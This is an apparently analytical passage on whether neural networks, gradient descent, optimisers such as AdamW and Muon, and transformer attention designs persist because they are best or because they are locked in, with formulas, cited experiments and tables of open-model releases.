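Suppose that most developers use attention and a rival design uses a running memory. To explain why attention persists, it would help to know whether the rival outperforms attention in a fair test, how much conversion would cost, and how quickly developers switch once the rival does better.

| Case | Test at equal compute | Cost of conversion | What developers do |
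|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance alone | The rival wins | Low | Most switch with their next model |
| Still the best | The rival loses | Low or high | They stay, and would lose quality by switching |
| Entrenchment without lock-in | Either can win | High | They stay if the rival loses, or pay to switch if it wins by enough |
| Lock-in | The rival wins | High | Most stay |

Researchers can test for lock-in by training the dominant design and a rival on the same data with the same amount of computation, then comparing their quality and running costs. If the rival does better and developers still don't adopt it, lock-in is a serious possibility. But the rival may be better only at small sizes, it may be worse at something the test didn't measure, or developers may not know about the result.

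A loss for the rival is ambiguous too, because engineers have had years to tune attention and equal compute doesn't make up for that. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a similar claim, that electric cars might have beaten petrol cars if engineers had worked on batteries since 1900, and point out that nobody can prove or refute it. In AI, researchers can at least put more effort into the rival and see whether the gap shrinks.

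The cost of conversion includes computation, engineers' time and any loss of quality. If converting a model costs $20 million and saves $15 million a year, it pays only if the model stays in use for more than 16 months. A developer who replaces models every year would do better to keep the old one as it is and use the new design for the next. So we also need to know the cost of switching at the start of a new model, when there are no trained parameters to convert but the developer may still depend on software and chips designed for attention. If this cost is lower than the gain and developers still don't switch, perhaps because each is waiting for the others, the lock-in is remediable.

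We should compare the speed of switching with how often developers replace their models. If they train a new one every year, a six-month delay after a rival design wins means little, but a three-year delay suggests that something is holding them back. We should watch developers rather than chatbot users, who may not notice the change.

Each test applies only to the level at which the two designs differ. If developers moved from attention to Mamba within a year, we would learn that the transformer had been easy to replace, but not whether gradient descent would be.

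## Neural networks and gradient descent

Neural networks have dominated AI for little more than a decade. The idea dates from the 1940s, and banks used neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s. But in 2011, researchers who wanted a program to recognise objects in photographs still usually designed features by hand, such as a summary of the directions of the edges in each patch of a picture. A classifier such as a support vector machine then learned how much weight to give each feature.

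AlexNet changed this in 2012 by winning the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Within two years, nearly all the leading entrants used neural networks. At about the same time, neural networks replaced speech recognition's Gaussian mixture models, which represent each sound as a blend of bell curves. Large companies began to replace phrase-based translation systems with neural networks around 2016.

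Hand-designed features had been a dominant design with years of expert work behind them, and developers abandoned them soon after they lost a fair test. So dominance at this level hasn't always meant lock-in. The comparison with today is imperfect, though, because far fewer products, chips and companies depended on the dominant design in 2012.

### Is the network still the core?

Many systems already combine a neural network with another component, such as a search program or a set of fixed rules. Such a system would count as a replacement for neural networks only if most of its abilities came from the other component. We can test this by removing each component in turn and seeing how much the system can still do.

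In a chatbot that uses a calculator, the neural network is clearly the core, because the chatbot can't read the question without it. Removing the calculator only causes more mistakes in arithmetic. The network is also the core of a chatbot with hand-written rules that block certain answers.

Game-playing programs are a less clear case. In AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, both the network and the search through possible moves are core. The program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it, a gap so large that the weaker version would almost never win. But Go programs that searched without a network had only reached the level of strong amateurs.

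In AlphaGeometry (2024), Google DeepMind combined a language model with a program that deduces facts about geometric figures by fixed rules. The deduction program solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems alone, 18 with hand-written advice on which extra points and lines to draw, and 25 when the language model suggested them instead. The deduction program is the core of the system, because the language model only suggests things to draw and couldn't prove anything by itself. The language model is valuable, but hand-written advice can partly replace it. The roles are reversed when a language model writes a whole proof and a proof checker such as Lean confirms it, since the checker only tests steps that the model has produced.

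FunSearch (2023), also from Google DeepMind, searches for programs. A language model proposes changes to a short program, a computer runs and scores each version, and the best versions go back to the model to change again. The network is the core of this search, though earlier researchers had evolved programs with random changes instead. But the finished program is ordinary code with no network. If companies used such programs where they now use models, they would still use neural networks to make their products, but the products would no longer contain them. A survey of how developers build AI would still show networks everywhere, even though the products belonged to a different class.

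Of these examples, only AlphaGeometry is built around something other than a neural network, and it works in one narrow field. Combining networks with search, proof or rules doesn't by itself end the dominance of neural networks.

### Why gradient descent needs a smooth error

Gradient descent uses the slope of the error to decide which way to move each parameter, so a slight change to a parameter has to change the error slightly. A language model's usual penalty has this property. If a small change to a parameter raises the probability of the correct token from 0.50 to 0.51, the penalty falls from 0.693 to 0.673. If we counted wrong guesses instead, a tiny change would usually leave the model's guesses the same, so the slope would be zero and wouldn't show which way to move the parameter.

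In gradient descent, every operation between the parameters and the error has to pass along information about the slope. This is one reason attention computes a weighted blend of earlier tokens instead of picking one. It is also why developers train with numbers that can change in very fine steps, even if they round them coarsely afterwards. In a spiking neural network, each unit either fires or doesn't, so it has no usable slope at the moment of firing. Researchers can substitute an artificial slope or avoid slopes, as in *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026).

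The final score doesn't have to be smooth for gradient descent to work. When a model answers a mathematics question during reinforcement learning, the score may depend only on whether the answer is right. But the probability that the model gives to its answer varies smoothly with the parameters, so gradient descent can make high-scoring answers more likely.

Smoothness lets developers calculate slopes very efficiently, using a method called backpropagation. The computer runs the model forwards to get the error, then works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to it. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much work as the forward one, so calculating all 175 billion slopes for GPT-3 takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Changing one parameter at a time and measuring the effect would take 175 billion forward passes.

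The main drawback is memory use. The computer has to store intermediate results for the backward pass, and the method that turns slopes into updates usually stores records of its own. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) note in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that these records typically take up much more memory than the parameters.

### Evolution strategies after pretraining

An evolution strategy needs only a score. It tests N copies of the model, each with small random changes to its parameters, and then updates the original:

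θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ R_n ε_n

Here ε_n is the random change to copy n, R_n is that copy's score relative to the average, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, now at 2, and its score is −(θ − 3)². A copy at 2.1 scores −0.81 and a copy at 1.9 scores −1.21. The difference of 0.40 over a distance of 0.2 gives a slope of 2, which equals the derivative at θ = 2.

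Evolution strategies find a slope by trial and error. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that if the random changes are small enough, the average update approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters grows. Evolution strategies therefore replace backpropagation, but whether they replace gradient descent depends on whether following a noisy estimate of the gradient counts as gradient descent. Researchers usually call them gradient-free because they never calculate a gradient directly.

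*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to fine-tune seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With only 30 copies per step, accuracy rose by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO, two standard kinds of reinforcement learning. One model with 3 billion parameters went from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5. All the methods used the same number of scored examples. Qiu and colleagues tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution strategy run.

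That lead may depend on the implementation, settings or evaluation. In the tests reported in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), evolution strategies came within three or four points of GRPO, but GRPO stayed ahead.

The evidence on side effects conflicts too. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give shorter answers, evolution strategies changed its other behaviour less than GRPO did for a similar reward. In the 2026 experiments, however, evolution strategies caused severe forgetting of earlier skills. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) notes that those experiments used models with only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and that the proposed cause of the forgetting was larger changes spread over more of the parameters. The tasks and models differed, so both findings could be right.

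Ordinary evolution strategies need a new random number for every parameter of every copy, which is slow when there are many copies. Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, a method that builds each matrix of random changes from two columns of random numbers. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, each copy needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with many copies.

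On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35 percent with EGGROLL and 23 percent with GRPO, on the same hardware for the same time. A model with 14 billion parameters improved from 13 to 30 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, after 12 hours on 32 chips. Both were RWKV-7 models, which have a running memory instead of attention and so leave more room for extra copies. With transformers from the Qwen family, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO.

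Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, halved the number of tests the method needs per random change by comparing each copy with the average of the others. At equal training time, their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly worse in none. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 14 percentage points higher than EGGROLL on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These results don't show whether the new version beats reinforcement learning, but gains of this size suggest that the approach can still be improved.

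All of these language models had already gone through pretraining with gradient descent. Evolution strategies replaced it only at the last stage.

### Training from scratch

Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a tiny language model from random parameters. It had six layers, each 256 numbers wide, and predicted text one character at a time. They chose a design that gradient descent can't easily train, with a running memory and 8-bit whole numbers throughout. Using 1,048,576 copies per step, they reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by gradient descent.

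This took about 180 times as much computing time. The transformer was also a weak baseline, because it was trained with plain gradient descent instead of the more elaborate version developers normally use for transformers. The result shows that evolution strategies can train a language model from scratch, and that they can learn more from a fixed amount of text when computing time is barely a constraint.

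Kaya and Hashemi give a formula that helps to explain the cost. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, and a score that changes in proportion to the parameters, the noise in the estimated gradient is:

(squared error) / (squared size of the true gradient) = [mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r] / N

N is the number of random directions, each tested with a step forwards and a step backwards, and r is the number of column pairs used to build each direction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 1, the numerator is about 16.8 million. Even with a million directions, the squared error would be about 17 times the squared size of the gradient. A large model has hundreds of such matrices, and changing them all at once adds more noise. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient for a batch of text in one forward and one backward pass.

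This formula makes it surprising that 30 copies were enough to fine-tune models with billions of parameters. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* cites research finding that only a few directions affect the error much during fine-tuning, so most of the noise may do little harm. If this is because of pretraining, evolution strategies work with so few copies only after gradient descent has done most of the training.

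*EA4LLM* (2025) makes the larger claim that an evolution strategy steadily lowered the pretraining loss of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For models with 4 billion or more, it used less than a quarter of the memory that gradient descent needs. But lowering the loss is a weak test. A stronger one would compare the finished models with ones trained by gradient descent on the same budget, and *EA4LLM* concedes that its method may learn less from each example.

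Other methods also avoid the backward pass:

- MeZO (2023) tests one random direction per step, forwards and backwards. It needs about as much memory as running the model, so it can fine-tune 30 billion parameters on a single 80-gigabyte chip. It too starts from a pretrained model. In pretraining, Sarkar and colleagues found that two copies per step, which is close to MeZO, did much worse than larger numbers.
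- Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm (2022) starts from random parameters and gives each layer its own target. Each layer still follows slopes, so the method removes the backward pass through the network without removing gradient descent. In recognising handwritten digits it roughly matched backpropagation, but needed about three times as many passes through the data.

Researchers continue to work on pretraining larger models without backward passes. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (2026), for example, pursues this by dividing up the model. So far, no developer of a leading model has reported pretraining it without gradient descent.

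### One level down: from Adam to Muon

The optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into updates, has been easier to change. Plain gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same step size. Adam, introduced in 2014, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its slope g and one of the slope squared:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

step = −η × m / (√v + ε)

β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because of the division by √v, a parameter whose slopes are always small moves about as far as one whose slopes are always large. AdamW, a version that also shrinks parameters slightly at each step, became the standard for language models. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists it among 36 innovations that went into pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

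Muon (2024) works on whole matrices of parameters. We can break down the proposed change to a matrix into separate patterns, each with its own strength, and a few strong patterns often drown out the rest. Muon makes their strengths roughly equal. It first scales the matrix so that no strength is above 1, then applies this formula to every strength s five times, with constants listed by Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*:

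s_new = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A pattern that starts with a strength of 1 ends at 0.70, and one that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.71. The computer gets this result by multiplying matrices, without having to find the patterns first.

Several large models have used Muon or a variant of it, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both released by Chinese companies in 2025. Muon takes the same gradients as Adam and returns the same kind of update, so developers can use both in one model. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on open language models for Portuguese, describes a trial run on 25 billion tokens in which gradients fluctuated less with Muon. The developers then used Muon for the attention and feed-forward layers and kept AdamW for normalisation and for the table that turns tokens into numbers.

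Switching from Adam to Muon takes more work in the largest models. Developers often split each matrix across many chips. This suits Adam, which updates each parameter separately, but Muon needs the whole matrix. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA wrote new training software that gives each chip entire layers.

### How much better is Muon?

Papers often claim that new optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many researchers had tuned AdamW badly. In one common setup for a model with 100 million parameters, changing only AdamW's step size made training up to twice as fast.

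They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers carefully and compared how many tokens each needed to reach the same loss. The best alternatives, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as efficient for models with 1.2 billion. A factor of 1.1 still saves 9 percent of the tokens, or about $9 million on a $100 million training run if the cost per token stays the same.

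If the gain kept shrinking at that rate, it would soon disappear. Khona and colleagues provide some evidence that it doesn't. They trained models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, and Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW in both. The test scores were less consistent:

| Test | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon with double batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
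| Coding | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

A batch is the text the model processes before each update. Muon's advantage was clearest with large batches, which are useful because they let more chips work in parallel. However, Khona and colleagues used a formula to carry step sizes over from one optimiser to another instead of tuning each optimiser separately. Wen and colleagues warn against this practice, which leaves some doubt about whether either optimiser performed as well as it could.

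Which optimizer is faster also depends on whether speed is measured by data or by time. In very small language models, with 18 and 34 million parameters, Akhtar and colleagues found that Muon did better in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW did better with equal training time. Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. The tests used basic code on one chip, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which good software reduced the overhead to less than 10 percent.

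An optimiser's advantage in pretraining loss may not last through fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that AdamW gives better results than Muon after fine-tuning if the model has seen enough data in pretraining. Larger models needed less data per parameter for AdamW to overtake Muon. If this trend extends to the leading models, which are very large and train on enormous amounts of text, some developers may have switched from AdamW to a worse optimiser.

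Muon has therefore not clearly won, and it is still changing quickly. Khona and colleagues list ten recent variants of it, and found a slight advantage for another optimiser, SOAP. All of these optimisers start from gradients calculated by backpropagation, so gradient descent has stayed fixed while the rule for turning gradients into weight updates keeps changing.

### Dominant or locked in?

The best reason to think that neural networks and gradient descent are dominant but not locked in is that developers have changed methods before. They dropped hand-designed features soon after AlexNet, and some have rewritten their training software for an optimiser that may reduce the number of tokens needed by only a tenth. They would presumably do at least as much to replace gradient descent with something better.

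Switching from gradient descent to evolution strategies might take little work in post-training, since evolution strategies can use the same models and much of the same software that answers users' questions. In pretraining, no other method has outperformed gradient descent at equal compute, so it may persist there simply because it is still the best method.

Testing a new idea doesn't always take a lot of compute either. Barnett estimates that the original AdamW experiments took 1.76 × 10^19 operations, or about five hours on one H100 chip at full speed. About half of the 36 innovations in the study could have come from researchers with no more than eight such chips. But Barnett chose innovations used in two transformers, so all of them fit inside a neural network trained by gradient descent. An idea that required replacing neural networks or gradient descent could take much more compute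 to test.

The case for lock-in is that alternatives to gradient descent have never been tested on equal terms. *Position* (2026) describes training without gradients as "underexplored, not underpowered" in its subtitle. Engineers designed the transformer for gradient descent and have spent years tuning both, on chips built for matrix multiplication. A new training method tested on a transformer therefore starts at a disadvantage. A new kind of model that has no usable gradients needs a new training method as well. Sarkar and colleagues had to change the model and the training method at once, and Altenberg's arithmetic suggests that such broad changes to a well-tuned design usually fail at first, even if further work would make them succeed.

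Neural networks and gradient descent may therefore lock each other in, and replacing one could make the other easier to replace. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that EGGROLL could train a network together with symbolic modules for memory or calculation, which have no gradients. If those modules did enough of the system's computation, the network might stop being its core.

The evidence so far suggests that pretraining still uses gradient descent because it is the best method, rather than because it is locked in. This evidence is weak because so few people have tried to build a rival. Researchers could learn more by training models of several sizes from scratch with an improved evolution strategy, to see whether the 180-fold gap in computing time shrinks as models get larger. The noise formula suggests that the gap would grow, because doubling the width of a matrix quadruples its number of parameters.

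## The transformer and its parts

Developers of open models usually publish the layout of every layer, so we can follow how the transformer's parts changed from 2017 to 2026. Several small parts had changed by about 2023 but have hardly changed since. Open models in 2026 use many kinds of attention, whereas most in 2023 used much the same kind.

Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer in 2017 to translate text, with one stack of blocks to read the source sentence (the encoder) and another to write the translation (the decoder). The first large change came in 2018, when OpenAI kept only the decoder for its first GPT model. Most language models since then have done the same. This removed about half of the original design, but people went on calling the result a transformer.

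| Part | Original transformer, 2017 | Typical open model, 2026 | When most open models switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | LayerNorm, after each layer | RMSNorm, usually before each layer | About 2023 |
| Position information | Wave patterns added to the input | Rotated queries and keys (RoPE) | About 2023 |
| Activation function | ReLU | SwiGLU | About 2023 |
| Feed-forward layer | One network | Many experts, with a few in use per token | About 2025, in large models |
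| Attention | Every head has its own keys and values | No single type | Not settled |

### The parts that settled

Meta's first LLaMA model, released in February 2023, combined RMSNorm, RoPE and SwiGLU, which came from three earlier papers. Most open models since then have used the same combination.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm both rescale the list of numbers that represents a token. LayerNorm subtracts the average and divides by the spread, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction:

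RMSNorm(x) = x / √(average of x²)

For the numbers 2, 4 and 6, LayerNorm gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and RMSNorm gives 0.46, 0.93 and 1.39. Zhang and Sennrich, who proposed RMSNorm in 2019, found that it gave about the same quality as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. Designers also moved normalisation from after each layer to before it, which makes deep models easier to train. They have settled less on where to normalise than on which formula to use. For example, OLMo 2 normalises each layer's output, and Gemma 3 normalises both input and output.

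The original transformer marked a token's position by adding a pattern of waves to its numbers. Rotary position embedding (RoPE, 2021) rotates the queries and keys instead, by an angle that grows with the position. Take a query at position m and a key at position n, each made of two numbers, that point in the same direction before the rotation. Their relevance score is then proportional to:

cos((m − n)θ)

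The score depends only on the distance between the tokens, so a word two places back is treated the same at position 5 as at position 5,000. Llama 4 leaves position information out of one attention layer in four, so not every layer needs it.

The activation function in 2017 was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. SwiGLU computes two versions of the feed-forward layer's intermediate numbers and multiplies them, so that one version controls how much of the other gets through:

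ReLU layer: W₂ max(0, W₁x)

SwiGLU layer: W₂ (swish(W₁x) × Vx), where swish(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

The extra matrix V adds parameters, so designers narrow the layer by a third. In a 2020 comparison at equal size, Noam Shazeer found that prediction error fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. He offered no explanation for the gain.

The mixture of experts took longer to become standard. In 2021 Google's Switch Transformer reached the quality of an ordinary transformer up to seven times as fast with the same computing resources. Mistral brought the idea to a popular open model in December 2023 with Mixtral 8x7B, which uses about 13 of its 47 billion parameters for each token. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven of the strongest open models of September 2026, and ten of them use only about 1 to 6 percent of their parameters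 for each token. The exception, Qwen3.8-27B, is much smaller than the others.

### Keeping a part because others use it

Measured gains don't fully explain why designers keep a component. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners*, trained a transformer to predict the next patch of a picture, in the form of a list of numbers. They then fine-tuned it to sort ImageNet photographs. They added four modern components in turn:

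| Components added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.2% |
| LayerScale | 77.4% |
| LayerScale and RoPE | 80.2% |
| LayerScale, RoPE and SwiGLU | Training failed |
| LayerScale, RoPE and QK-Norm | 81.1% |
| All four | 81.3% |

LayerScale multiplies each layer's output by small learned numbers, and QK-Norm normalises queries and keys before the model compares them. RoPE was clearly worth having. SwiGLU raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, or about 100 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, a gain that could easily be chance. It also made training unstable without QK-Norm. Xu and colleagues say they kept SwiGLU anyway to stay aligned with recent vision and language models and compatible with future designs.

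This is small-scale entrenchment, since one team keeps the part because other teams have it. It probably does little harm, because SwiGLU has almost no downside for these models and its gain in language models looks more solid. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this first-degree path dependence.

The conventional size of attention heads may limit performance more. The base version of the 2017 transformer gave each head a key of 64 numbers, and Llama 3 uses 128. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) compares many narrow heads with a few wide ones, keeping the number of parameters, the computation and the stored keys and values essentially the same.

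The models were tested on RULER, a set of 13 tasks such as finding a fact hidden in a text, with inputs of up to about 262,000 tokens. At 3 billion parameters, a model with 128-number keys scored 35.9 and one with 512-number keys scored 50.9. At 0.6 billion, the averages over three runs were 31.3 and 41.2, though single runs varied by several points. Prediction error and scores on short tasks hardly differed, and among the smaller models, the one with the lowest prediction error wasn't the best at retrieval.

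The 3-billion-parameter comparison used a single run per design, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But a developer who compares designs by prediction error, as most do, wouldn't have noticed the gain. A design that would be easy to change can persist because nobody knows there is anything to gain from changing it.

Tokui and colleagues also repeated the training on long texts with the attention weight matrices frozen. Models with wide heads still improved by 7.4 points on average, while models with narrow heads didn't improve. Much of the benefit must therefore have come through other parts of the model, which could adapt better when the heads were wide. An engineer can change the heads without redesigning those other parts, but the change still affects what they learn.

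### Attention splits into several designs

Designers have tried to reduce the cost of attention on long texts in four main ways.

- They keep full attention, in which every token can look at all earlier ones, but store less for each token. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several heads share one set of keys and values. In multi-head latent attention (MLA), the model stores a compressed version of them.
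- They use local attention in some or all layers, so that a token sees only its recent neighbours there.
- They use sparse attention, in which the model first picks out the tokens or blocks that look relevant, and then reads only those.
- They replace attention with a running memory in most layers and keep it in the rest. This makes a hybrid model.

The running memory of Mamba-2, a 2024 successor to Mamba, shows what a model gives up by not storing every token. Tan and colleagues write it as:

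H_t = a_t H_{t−1} + b_t u_tᵀ

r_t = H_tᵀ c_t

H is the memory, a table of fixed size. At token t, the model keeps a fraction a_t of the old table and adds the new content u_t in a place that b_t determines. It then reads from the place that c_t determines. The contribution of an earlier token i to this reading is:

(c_t · b_i) × (a_{i+1} × … × a_t) × u_i

The term c_t · b_i measures how well the reading at token t matches what the model wrote at token i, much as attention compares a query with a key. The product of the a's gives the decay since token i. If a is always 0.99, a token's contribution shrinks to 37 percent after 100 further tokens and to 0.004 percent after 1,000. The model recalculates a for each token, so it can keep important information for longer. But all the tokens share one table, so their contributions become harder to tell apart as the text grows.

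A few attention layers can recover the details, and the storage saving is still large. If three-quarters of Llama 3 70B's layers used a running memory instead of attention, storing a million tokens would take about 82 gigabytes instead of 328, plus a small fixed amount for the running memories.

### What 59 releases show

Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, asked whether developers were converging on one of these designs. They compiled 59 records of model releases between October 2022 and September 2026, from 14 model lines such as Llama, DeepSeek and Alibaba's own Qwen. Models released together with the same attention design count as one record, and a version released separately gets its own. They took the designs from official papers, model descriptions and configuration files. They didn't guess at undisclosed designs, so they left out Kimi k1.5, leaving 58 records.

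They classify 32 of the 58 as having one main type of attention and the other 26 as hybrid. None of the 6 from 2022–23 are hybrid, compared with 9 of the 25 from 2024–25 and 17 of the 27 from 2026. They conclude that attention design is diversifying rather than converging.

Their "hybrid" is broader than a mix of attention and running memory, since it includes models that alternate local and full attention. Sorting the same records by the four approaches gives this:

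| Attention design | 2022–23 | 2024–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Local attention in some or all layers | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Sparse attention | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Running memory in some layers | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| All records | 6 | 25 | 27 |

Some models fit more than one row, and the table puts any model with running memory in the last row. The clearest change is the fall in full attention, from 5 of 6 records to 5 of 27. True hybrids grew much less, from 24 percent of records in 2024–25 to 33 percent in 2026. Six of the nine hybrids in 2026 are Qwen models, all from one developer. Even when each of the 14 lines is counted once, by its latest releases, only three have full attention throughout: MiniCPM, K2 and Mistral.

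The eleven strong open models come from the company Artificial Analysis's ranking on 22 September 2026. Five have running-memory layers, and only one, K2-Horizon, has full attention in every layer. Kimi K3 and two of the Qwen3.8 models have three running-memory layers for each attention layer. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 60 layers with local attention and 10 with full attention. Tan and colleagues warn that a model's rank also depends on its size and training, so the comparison doesn't show that any type of attention makes models better.

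All eleven can still look up individual earlier tokens in some layers, and so can every other model in the inventory whose design is known. This is weaker evidence for attention than it seems, because Tan and colleagues chose which model lines to include, and the inventory lacks attention-free ones such as Falcon Mamba and RWKV.

The leading closed models are missing too, because their developers do not disclose their designs in comparable detail. OpenAI called GPT-4 "Transformer-style" in 2023 but withheld its size and architecture. Barnett notes that the list of 36 innovations has the same gap, since it omits anything that closed developers invented and kept secret. If closed models have settled on one kind of attention, the public record wouldn't show it.

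These histories don't fit the theory of core and peripheral components well. Based on the pleiotropies in the map of a language model, the theory predicts that attention would stay fixed while normalisation, position information and the activation function kept changing. Instead, these smaller parts settled while attention kept changing.

One likely reason is that changes to the small parts could no longer improve the model much. Long inputs also became more important as people gave models whole books and large programs to read, and full attention takes a lot of compute on long inputs. By Altenberg's arithmetic, changing a core component is unlikely to improve the product only while the product does well on the functions that component affects. The new layers also fit the existing connections to the rest of the model, as mixtures of experts did.

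Sharing information between layers, a recent development, could make attention harder to change again. In five of the 2026 records, a layer reuses information from an earlier layer, such as which tokens to read. This saves work, but an engineer who redesigns the earlier layer has to consider every layer that relies on it.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax adopted a hybrid design early and then gave it up. MiniMax-01 and MiniMax-M1, both from the first half of 2025, had seven layers of Lightning Attention, a kind of running memory, for each layer of ordinary attention. MiniMax-M2 used ordinary attention in every layer. MiniMax first released M2 in October 2025, although Tan and colleagues record it under May 2026. Correcting the date would only raise their hybrid share for 2026 from 63 to 65 percent.

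MiniMax's pretraining team gave its reasons in a blog post at the time. The hybrid had matched full attention on the usual tests, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. Finding such weaknesses takes harder tests and a lot of computation. The software for models with a running memory was also less mature, which made it harder, for example, to store the memory in low-precision numbers or to reuse work when many requests begin with the same text. The team still expected kinds of attention that need less computation to eventually become the better choice, as texts grow longer faster than computing power increases.

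The complaint about reasoning suggests that MiniMax kept full attention because it was the better design, but the one about software suggests entrenchment, since engineers had spent years writing tools for ordinary attention. MiniMax didn't say how much each complaint mattered.

Moonshot AI reached the opposite conclusion in the same month. It reported that a hybrid with three running-memory layers for each attention layer had beaten full attention in matched training runs, and it later built its Kimi K3 model this way. The two companies used different kinds of running memory and different proportions of running-memory layers to attention layers, so both may be right about their own designs.

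MiniMax also moved away from full attention. MiniMax-M3, from June 2026, has three layers of full attention and 57 of sparse attention. The MiniCPM line changed even more often, from MLA in 2024 to sparse attention in 2025, then to a mix of running memory and sparse attention in February 2026, and back to full attention in a small model that September. Developers who switch this often aren't locked in to one kind of attention, at least when they start a new model.

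### Replacing the architecture or improving its parts

Researchers have estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular innovations. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time, which accounted for a factor of less than 10. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10, so most of the gain remained unexplained.

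They then trained transformers and LSTMs (the networks with a running memory that were standard before 2017) at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, while the advantage from many of the other innovations stayed roughly the same. Extrapolating to the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

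A small difference in how fast two designs improve with computation can become a large difference in efficiency. Suppose, using invented exponents, that the avoidable part of the error shrinks in proportion to C^−0.05 for an old design and C^−0.06 for a new one, where C is the computation relative to a small run in which they tie. To match the new design, the old one needs C^1.2, so the new one is C^0.2 times as efficient. That is a factor of 10 when C is 100,000 and a factor of 100 when C is 10 billion. An improvement that saves 10 percent at every size still saves only 10 percent in the largest runs.

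If Gundlach and colleagues are right, switching from LSTMs to the transformer did more for the largest models than all the changes to the transformer's parts. A replacement for the transformer could therefore help far more than another activation function, but it might look unimpressive in a small test. The estimate depends on a long extrapolation, because nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of a leading model. LSTMs also date from the 1990s, and today's running-memory designs may improve with scale much faster than they did.

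Testing a broad change doesn't always take more compute than testing a narrow one. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 operations, on a single machine with eight chips. The experiments that introduced RMSNorm, a narrower change, took more than three times as many. The main obstacle to replacing the transformer may therefore be the compute needed to show that a new design still works in a very large model, which neither figure includes.

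Spiro claims that the supply of new architectures is running out. He counted 125 named AI architectures from 2012 to 2024, with peaks in 2017 and 2021. The running total fits an S-shaped curve that levels off at about 142, so 88 percent of all the architectures AI will ever have would have appeared by the end of 2024. But an S-shaped curve often fits a growing total even when it is too early to tell where the total will stop. The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate architecture. The inventory of Tan and colleagues includes several kinds of sparse attention and running memory that appeared after 2024, and if each of these is an architecture, they already fill much of the gap between 125 and 142.

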